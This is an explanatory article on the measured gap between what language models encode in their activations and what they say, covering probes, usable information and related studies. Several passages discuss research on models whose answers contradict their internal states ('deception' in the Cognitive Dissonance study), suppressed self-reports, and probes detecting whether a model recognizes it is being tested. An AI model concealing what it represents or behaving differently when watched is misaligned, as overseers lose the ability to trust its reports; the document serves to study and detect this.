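# Measuring the Gap Between What Language Models Represent and What They Say

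## From internal states to words

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Between input and output, it works only with vectors, long lists of numbers that hold what the network has computed so far. Users see only the text, but researchers with access to the vectors have reported since at least 2022 that the two do not always match. A simple program that reads the vectors can sometimes pick the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong.

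Someone reading a model's internal state may be able to use information about a topic that someone reading its text cannot. This shortfall is the codification loss. Researchers can ask how large it is, at which step it arises, and how much of it comes from the way they measure it. The answers matter to anyone who checks a model's work by reading what it writes, and to engineers who build systems in which models send each other messages.

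### One question, from tokens to an answer

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations inside each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Both operations add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total at each token position the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

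To finish the sentence about legs, the model has to work out which animal spins webs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traced this prompt through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. The method found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the matching "ant" component and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, the same kind of swap produced the answer that fit the substituted concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

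Only the vector at the last position, after the last layer, feeds directly into the next token. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

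$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "8", "6" and "4", with logits of 5, 3 and 2. Their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Decoding turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the prompt, and the model runs again to get the next. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Here it might state that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs. Each token becomes input for predicting later tokens, so the middle step now exists in the text as well as in the activations.

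Rerunning the whole network over the whole text for every new token would be slow. Attention works by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one, and then mixing in the earlier positions' "value" vectors according to how well they match. Keys and values for earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, showed that this store saves time and adds no information. Keys and values are fixed projections of the residual stream. When the team deleted the cache in six small models and recomputed everything under greedy decoding, the models produced exactly the same tokens. (In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, the recomputation also needs each token's position in the window.)

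Their argument holds at every layer, down to the starting vectors, which depend only on the tokens. So the text so far and the model's weights determine everything the model computes. An identical copy that read the same text would also arrive at "spider". What a reader of the text misses therefore depends on that reader's methods and context.

### Where something can drop out

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost never end up in the same internal state, even though a model's layers average, normalize and squash their inputs. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind these models, the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the function is either zero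 everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw hits with probability zero. The function is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one, and training by gradient descent preserves this property.

The team also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that shared a vector. Their algorithm, SipIt, rebuilds the exact prompt from the vectors at every position in one layer. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed vector. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. The guarantee can fail under quantization, which rounds a model's numbers coarsely, or if two tokens have exactly the same starting vector.

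*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the output, showing that in exact arithmetic the full list of next-token probabilities still identifies the prompt. Real models round their numbers, so this result also describes an idealized model. Both results concern only whether states differ at all, even if the difference is far too small or too tangled for any practical reader to detect.

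In practice, internal content can be lost well before the output. In one of the Claude experiments, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. "Orange" was the top readout across a range of layers. In the final layers, the next fragment of "crookedly" replaced it, and the model copied the sentence as instructed. Those layers mostly help predict the next token, and content irrelevant to that token may barely affect the logits.

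Choosing a token then discards nearly all the information in the probabilities. Suppose the logits in the three-word example had been 2, 1.8 and 1.7, for probabilities of about 39%, 32% and 29%. Greedy decoding would still print "8", so a reader cannot tell whether the model was nearly certain or close to guessing. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods for passing internal states between models, calculates that a token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, compared with a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits for one internal vector. That capacity is an upper limit, and a vector may hold much less about any given question. The answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one bit, which easily fits in a token, so limited token capacity cannot explain why a model computes such an answer but fails to state it.

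A second model that receives the text has to convert the tokens into its own embeddings, run those through its own layers and fill its own KV cache before it writes anything. The text doesn't include the alternatives to which the sender assigned high probability, or those probabilities, unless the sender wrote them out. Usually the receiver also has different weights or lacks the prompt that led to the message, so it cannot repeat the sender's computation.

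### Comparing a score with an answer

Researchers comparing a model's activations with its answers need a metric that works for both, because an activation yields a graded score and an answer is often just YES or NO. They usually use the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model judges three true statements and two false ones, and each statement's score is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. The true statements score 4, 3 and 1.5, and the false ones score 2 and 0.5. The AUC is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The true statement scores higher in every pair except 1.5 against 2, which is five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

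But all five numbers are above zero, so under greedy decoding the model answers YES every time. Its accuracy is 60%, and using the answers as scores gives an AUC of 0.5 because they are all tied. The printed answers therefore don't separate true from false at all, even though the logits do so fairly well.

The measure came into wide use in medicine. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists using one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without. Across all 2,958 pairs of one patient with disease and one without, the AUC was 0.893. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off chosen between YES and NO,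 so it is useful for finding information that a model's answers leave out. For the same reason, a high AUC does not show whether the model's own cut-off is sensible.

### Four situations that go by one name

Researchers apply the word "gap" to cases that have little in common beyond a mismatch between vectors and text.

The spider is an example of content that a model encodes and uses but leaves out of its answer. The omission isn't an error, since the prompt called for a number and the model gave the right one. The model would probably name the animal if asked a follow-up question.

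Text that states the opposite of what the activations indicate is more troubling. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that assigned high probability to "yes" when asked "Is Sting a police officer?" A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, picked "no". The team tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On a set of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On general yes-or-no questions drawn from search queries, the two were almost equal, at 61.8% for GPT-J and 62.5% for the probe.

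A model may also be unable to produce a word it recognizes, even when given the definition and asked for the word. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, a definition of "unilateralism", and it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order they tried. When told that the word begins with "u", it produced the word in 20 of 20 samples, compared with 0 of 20 new samples without the letter. Few cases are this clear, but models often recognize words they fail to produce. Six models persistently failed on 15–29% of the English items, and among failures with a clear recognition result, recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by about 11 to 1. Supplying the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points over a plain retry.

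The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks because a model can infer which option fits a definition. When Xia and colleagues removed the right word and left a plausible wrong one, models chose the wrong word 28–41% of the time. The letter cue avoids that problem, but their controls cannot show whether the cue helps a model retrieve a stored word or just narrows its search.

In the remaining situation, the sender puts the content into words but the receiver cannot recover it. Liu points to messages that refer to "the previous step" or "that approach", and to agents that disagree about terminology or about who is doing what. A receiver that never saw the previous step cannot tell what the phrase refers to, however capable it is. The same sentence may be clear to a reader who has the context, so this loss depends on both models and cannot be determined from the sender alone.

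These cases need different remedies. A better question might elicit "spider", and giving the first letter elicits "unilateralism", but neither would help a receiver that lacks the context of a message.

### Representing, knowing and concealing

A model represents a fact if its activations carry a signal that can be used to predict that fact. Herrmann and Levinstein require more before they call a representation belief-like. It should be accurate on facts the model would be expected to get right. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change whether it is represented as true, but negating it does. It should also work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each of these four criteria to a greater or lesser degree.

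Their own earlier tests show why accuracy is not enough. Probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts fell to 40–60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negations. The probes had detected one of the many properties, such as "true and easy to verify online", that coincide with truth on simple affirmative sentences.

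The swap from "spider" to "ant" gives direct evidence that the model uses the representation, which a probe's accuracy never does. The swap does not test coherence or uniformity, however. *Before the Word* (2026) uses careful wording in its study of small models that read a description of an object and may fail to name it. It reports "name information" in the model's state, measured against matched controls, and does not claim that the model knows the name.

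Concealment is a stronger claim. The model must know the fact, and something must keep it out of the text because of the effect it would have on a reader. Liu and colleagues use the label "deception" for cases where the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is confidently correct. They call this necessary but insufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Even this pattern was rare on two of their three datasets. Most disagreements arose where the answer or the probe was uncertain, or because each did better on different questions. The models they tested, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, are tiny by 2026 standards, so the low rate is a poor guide to current models, though the distinction between this pattern and concealment still applies to them.

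Withholding is one of several possible reasons why a model describes itself wrongly, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tried to separate them. Models' self-descriptions were stable across elicitations, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but they fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them. The study found suppression in places, but removing it did not restore self-knowledge. Some self-ratings did carry a real signal, but a high rating went with more of a trait in some models and less of it in others. Someone who took the reversed ratings at face value might well suspect a lie, even though those ratings still carried information about the trait.

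## What codification loss is and how to define it

People lose something when they put what they know into words, and scholars studied that loss long before language models existed. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." His example, which *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* quotes, was driving, a skill that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. Economists call this kind of knowledge tacit, and knowledge that people have written down codified.

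### Knowledge that stays out of documents

In *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, the business researchers Kogut and Zander (1992) used the idea to explain why firms exist. They argued that firms are better than markets at sharing what their members know, including both information and know-how, such as how to organize a research team. If so, knowledge that is hard to write down should spread mostly within firms.

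Kogut and Zander (2003, first published in 1993) tested this in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* by surveying project engineers. The engineers described 82 cases in which a company had transferred the manufacture of one of 35 Swedish innovations abroad. Half of these transfers went to wholly owned subsidiaries, and the rest to licensees, joint ventures and other partners. The survey scored each technology's codifiability, which is how far people had recorded the knowledge in documents such as blueprints. In their regression, raising codifiability by one standard deviation roughly halved the odds that the technology went to a subsidiary.

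One explanation is that colleagues share a code. Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, write of "shared coding schemes" that help a firm's members pass on new skills. An outside licensee with the same manual may lack some of the code needed to understand it. The evidence is indirect, because there was no survey data on what the recipients could do.

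Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, argued that economists were calling knowledge "tacit", as if it could not be written down, when it simply had not been. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, describes their alternative, which separates knowledge that is already articulated, knowledge that could be but isn't, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. Whether people write something down depends on the effort and expense involved and on what they gain. Someone has to develop the concepts and vocabulary, which Cowan and colleagues call a codebook, and keep it up to date. Some groups know their codebook so well that they never consult it, so a visitor may take their knowledge for tacit.

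This objection applies to the Swedish survey. Its scale measured how much people had written about a technology, so it could not distinguish one that nobody could describe from one that nobody had bothered to describe.

A codebook also makes the answer depend on the reader. Cowan and colleagues accept that a text one person can use may mean nothing to another. Polanyi, as Kimble explains, went further and thought all words and formulas are meaningless until readers combine them with their own knowledge, so no text is ever fully explicit.

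Language models raise the same questions. When a model's text omits something, perhaps no text could have conveyed it, or perhaps the prompt didn't require it, as with the unnamed spider. But researchers can copy a model's entire internal state, unlike a driver's, and test what a reader could learn from the copy. This makes it possible to measure the loss.

### Why mutual information is not enough

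Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether a claim is true. Its entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the answer is, in bits. A claim that is as likely to be true as false has an entropy of 1 bit, one that is 90% likely to be true has 0.47 bits, and a certain one has none. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

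$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what computation can do to this quantity. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Anything computed from $X$ alone has at most as much mutual information with $Y$ as $X$ has. A model computes its text from its internal state, perhaps with random draws that are independent of $Y$, so turning the state into text can reduce the mutual information with $Y$ but cannot increase it.

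But mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in a public-key code. The encrypted text has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a real reader without the key could learn almost nothing from it.

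The problem is worse for language models because they are injective, meaning that different prompts almost never produce the same internal state. The activations at any layer therefore identify the prompt and have exactly as much mutual information with $Y$ as the prompt does. If the prompt is "Is 391 a prime number?", the vectors that the model first looks up for these tokens already have as much mutual information with the answer as the activations at any later layer, so mutual information doesn't measure the computation that goes into finding the answer.

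Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions to injectivity where they seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, but found no match. On GPT-2 Small, their SipIt algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. SipIt also recovered every test prompt from two larger models whose weights the team had rounded to four bits, which the theorem does not cover.

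Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. This is right about mutual information, but a given reader may not be able to recover that information. SipIt, for instance, works only for a reader who has the model's weights. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly calls a model invertible if someone can find the inverse in practice. Models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because transformer layers can map different inputs to the same output if arbitrary vectors are allowed.

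### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues solve the problem by limiting the reader. They define a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible answer. Its score is the surprise at the right answer, or minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. A rule that gave the right answer 90% scores 0.15 bits, and one that gave it 10% scores 3.32. The best average score in the family replaces entropy:

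$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\right]$$

Usable information, which the literature calls $\mathcal{V}$-information and writes as $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the difference:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Usable information measures how much the input improves the best predictions a reader can make with a given family of rules. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If the family contains only linear rules, it may be far smaller. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, a representation that encodes $Y$ in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with $Y$ but little usable information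 about it.

The direction of the arrow in the notation matters because prediction may be easy one way and hard the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product is slow.

Xu and colleagues require every family to let the reader ignore the input, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which is negative in individual cases where the reader would have predicted better without the input. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the input gives a reader good grounds for assigning one claim a 90% chance of being true, but the claim is false. The reader's surprise is 3.32 bits, compared with 1 bit without the input, so the input carried −2.32 bits in that case.

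To estimate usable information, researchers train a predictor from the family on labeled examples and take its average score. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, if the family is not too complex. The predictor can overfit the examples if the family is very flexible, or miss a real relationship if the family is very simple. When $Y$ is a list of numbers and the reader uses linear regression, usable information is proportional to the fraction of variance explained.

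### The definition and a worked example

Write $S$ for a model's internal state and $T$ for its text. The codification loss for a question $Y$ and a reader with methods $\mathcal{V}$ is

$$L_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y)$$

This is a working definition. Both terms are standard quantities, but their difference is not an established measure. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives a similar definition, in which a model "knows" something to the degree that a linear reader can predict it from the activations, and "expresses" it to the degree that the answer predicts it. The paper estimates both with the AUC instead of in bits.

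Imagine a sender that judges many claims, half of them true. Its credence in a claim, the probability it gives to the claim being true, is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1, with each value equally common. The credences are calibrated, so 90% of the claims at 0.9 are true, 60% of those at 0.6, and so on. The reader knows all this and can use any prediction rule.

Before any message arrives, the reader's uncertainty about a claim is 1 bit. Seeing the credence reduces it to 0.469 bits if the credence is 0.9 or 0.1, and to 0.971 bits if it is 0.6 or 0.4. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.720 bits, so the credence carries 0.280 bits of information about whether the claim is true.

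The sender now says "yes" when its credence is above one half and "no" otherwise. The claims that get a "yes" are those with credence 0.9 or 0.6, and 75% of them are true. The reader is left with 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the answer carries 0.189 bits. The loss is 0.091 bits, about a third of the information the sender had.

| What the reader sees | Usable information (bits) | Codification loss (bits) | AUC |
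|---|---|---|---|
| The credence itself | 0.280 | none | 0.825 |
| "Yes" or "no" | 0.189 | 0.091 | 0.75 |
| "Yes" every time | 0 | 0.280 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" or "no" with "surely" or "probably" | 0.280 | 0 | 0.825 |

Adding one word removes the loss, because the sender then has four messages for the four credences. In Cowan and colleagues' terms, the sender's confidence was unwritten but writable.

Constant agreement also occurs in practice. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, so its answers carried no information about validity. Yet the difference between its YES and NO logits distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887.

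The formula uses a single $\mathcal{V}$, but vectors and sentences are different kinds of input, so anyone who applies it has to specify which rules the reader may use on each. In the example, the reader knew that "yes" meant 75%. If we compared a probe trained on thousands of labeled activations with a person who read the answers without any such training, the measured loss would include the difference between the two readers.

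Because codification loss is computed by subtraction, it can also be zero when a limited reader of the text would still gain from seeing the state. For example, the state might help with some claims and the text with others. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one source adds for a reader who already has another. If the reader is unlimited and the text is computed from the state alone, what the state adds to the text equals the codification loss. For a limited reader, the two can differ.

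### Capacity is not content

The number of bits needed to store a vector is a poor measure of how much a reader can learn from it. Yet a popular argument for a large codification loss relies on Liu's comparison of capacities, about 15 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a vector. The vector figure is imprecise even as a measure of storage, since 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each take up 131,072 bits.

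The text so far fully determines the vector, so the vector cannot carry more information about the text than the text itself contains. At 17 bits per token, a 100-token prompt contains at most 1,700 bits, and the vector at its end can carry no more than that. Filling 40,000 bits would take a prompt of more than 2,300 tokens.

The figure for tokens is also an upper limit. In the spider example's three-word vocabulary, with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, a sampled token gives only about 0.76 bits to someone who already knows those probabilities. But messages are rarely one token long, and Liu notes that a longer message can encode more. At 15 bits per token, a 100-token message can encode up to 1,500 bits, close to the 1,700 bits that the 100-token prompt could supply.

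The comparison also leaves out what the receiver already has. An identical copy of the sender with the same prompt can recompute the vector, so it needs no message, however many bits the vector takes to store. For a receiver without the prompt, the loss can be real, and sending vectors directly might avoid it. The size of the loss depends on what the message omits and what the receiver needs, which a count of bits per token doesn't measure.

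### How the loss depends on the question and the reader

Codification loss depends on the question, as the sender with four credences shows. Suppose the reader wants to know how confident the sender is, not whether the claim is true. The credence gives the full answer, which is 1 bit of information. A bare "yes" gives no information about confidence, because credences of 0.9 and 0.6 produce it equally often. The same answers therefore lose a third of the information about the claim and all of the information about the sender's confidence.

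The reader matters just as much. Suppose a reader takes "surely" to mean 99% and "probably" to mean 90%, and cannot adjust. Their average surprise is 1.05 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit they would get by ignoring the messages. The same messages lose nothing for a reader who knows the sender's habits, but they are useless to this one, just as a manual can be useless to a licensee who lacks the codebook.

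Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes a similar distinction between questions for models that describe an activation in English. Denamganaï proves that, for questions the conversation itself settles, going from the transcript to the activation and then to the description can lose information at each step but never add any. Someone who wants to know what the user asked for should therefore read the transcript.

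The proof does not cover questions about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. The transcript shows the hint and the answer but not whether one led to the other. To find out, Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint. A reader with the weights can do that, so access to this information also depends on the reader.

### When writing adds information

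Usable information can increase when someone computes on the input, so the codification loss can be negative. For example, decrypting an enemy message adds no information about the enemy's plans, but it lets an ordinary reader learn them. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They disagree only about the label, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, not usable information.

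Language models can do something similar when they reason in writing. Suppose a model has to judge whether numbers are prime, and half of them are. A probe on its activations at the end of the prompt extracts 0.1 bits about the answer. The model then writes out its attempts to divide by one number after another. For 391, it writes that 17 times 23 is 391, so the number is not prime. If it gets every case right, its text carries the full 1 bit, and the loss is −0.9 bits. Each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers, with the earlier steps as input.

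The sign of the loss can therefore depend on when researchers read the model's activations. Activations at the end of the prompt precede the written reasoning, so the finished text reflects all the computation done in between, while they don't. Activations at the end of the reasoning already reflect that computation, and a probe might extract at least as much from them as a reader gets from the text.

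A forced one-word answer cannot produce such gains. The final activation determines the logit margin, the difference between the scores for YES and NO, and the margin determines the answer. Villuri and colleagues show that even an ideal reader cannot predict better from the answer than from the margin, or better from the margin than from the activation. Extended reasoning, by contrast, can lead to better predictions than the margin allowed before the model began to write. A negative loss on forced one-word answers therefore suggests a weak reader of the activations or too few examples.

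## How probes read information from activations

Calculating a codification loss requires reading the model's internal state, which most studies do with a probe. A probe is a trained classifier, so its score depends on its design and training examples as well as on the model.

### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the truth of simple claims. They collect claims such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" and label each one true or false. They run every claim through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and save the activation at one layer and one token position. Many researchers choose the last token because by then the model has processed the whole claim.

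The standard probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels, a procedure called logistic regression. The researchers then score the probe on a test set of claims left out of training. They need a third set of claims to choose the layer, because the best of 80 layers on the test set will look good partly by luck. The test score estimates how much information a linear rule can extract from the activation.

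A mean-difference probe skips the fitting and uses the average activation of the true claims minus the average activation of the false ones as its weights. Imagine activations of only two numbers, where a true claim gives $(1+n, n)$, a false one gives $(-1+n, n)$, and $n$ reflects how long the sentence is compared with the average. The difference in means is $(2, 0)$, so this probe uses only the first number, which also rises with length, and mistakes very long false claims for true ones. Logistic regression can learn the weights $(1, -1)$, which cancel the effect of length. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared both types on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, and chose logistic regression for its performance across different kinds of truth.

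Mean-difference probes also depend heavily on the wording of the examples. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to show whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. Each probe is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 pairs of wordings. Two probes built from the same wordings but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Probes built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Larger models in one family tended to score higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15.

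Nonlinear probes are small neural networks that can detect patterns no weighted sum can, such as a property that holds when exactly one of two features is present. They can also compute more of the property themselves instead of reading it from the activations, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes need labels, so they can't be trained on questions whose answers nobody knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get around this with contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They turned each question into a contrast pair: "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). From each activation they subtracted the average for its group, to remove the obvious difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No". They then trained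 a linear probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term of the loss penalizes a probe unless its probabilities for the two statements add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by always giving 50%, so the second term pushes the smaller of the two probabilities toward zero. To answer a question, the probe averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever labeling was more accurate.

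Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations stayed above 82%.

The method assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question is consistent in this way. For any such feature, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe can output 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero,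 the lowest possible value.

The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave film reviews to the model Chinchilla and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods could then tell positive reviews from negative ones no better than chance, and many CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. Unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be what the model treats as true.

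Labels rule out features that don't predict them, such as "Banana", but not features that happen to match the labels in the training data.

### When the probe does the work

Activations at any layer identify the prompt, so a flexible enough probe trained on enough examples could work out the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

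| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The scores on the real task are almost the same, but the large network could have reached its score mostly by memorizing, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a control task is only valid if the activations do not help with it. But a tag fixed by the word is easy to learn from any activation that encodes the word.

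A good control has to rule out the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a chain of thought will help a model recover the answer. Activations from early positions help more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

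Part of a measured gap between a probe and a model's answers can also come from training the probe but not the model. Liu and colleagues checked this by training GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs. Its answers then scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe of the original model on science questions and 4.0 points higher on factual claims, but 1.7 points lower on the search queries.

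### What the text already gives away

A probe may also succeed by detecting clues in the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such clues go by training classifiers on the text alone, using short sequences of letters or words. Garg calls the result the floor, and the best score anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The share of the distance that a probe covers is

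$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg compared probes with text-only classifiers in well-known probing studies. In one study, probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy, while the text-only classifier scored 92–98%. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the result can't show whether the model represents them.

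Truth probes did better, but only under a stricter test. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the text-only classifier reached 97–99% accuracy, so a probe could add almost nothing. When Garg trained the classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish-English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes therefore closed 94% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 100%.

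Researchers hold out whole groups of examples, such as a topic, a template or a dataset, because a random split puts near-copies of the training sentences into the test set. But a held-out group can still share other patterns with the training data that the probe could rely on. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about one subject transferred perfectly to other subjects, but concedes that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared.

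Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide information. A word's identity usually settles its part of speech. A layer that encoded only the ambiguous cases would score below a baseline that knows just the word, even though it adds something the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving both probes the baseline $B$, and only one of them the activation:

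$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Conditional probing estimates the conditional version of usable information. On RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades. To study codification loss, researchers can use the model's answer or its logit margin as the baseline $B$.

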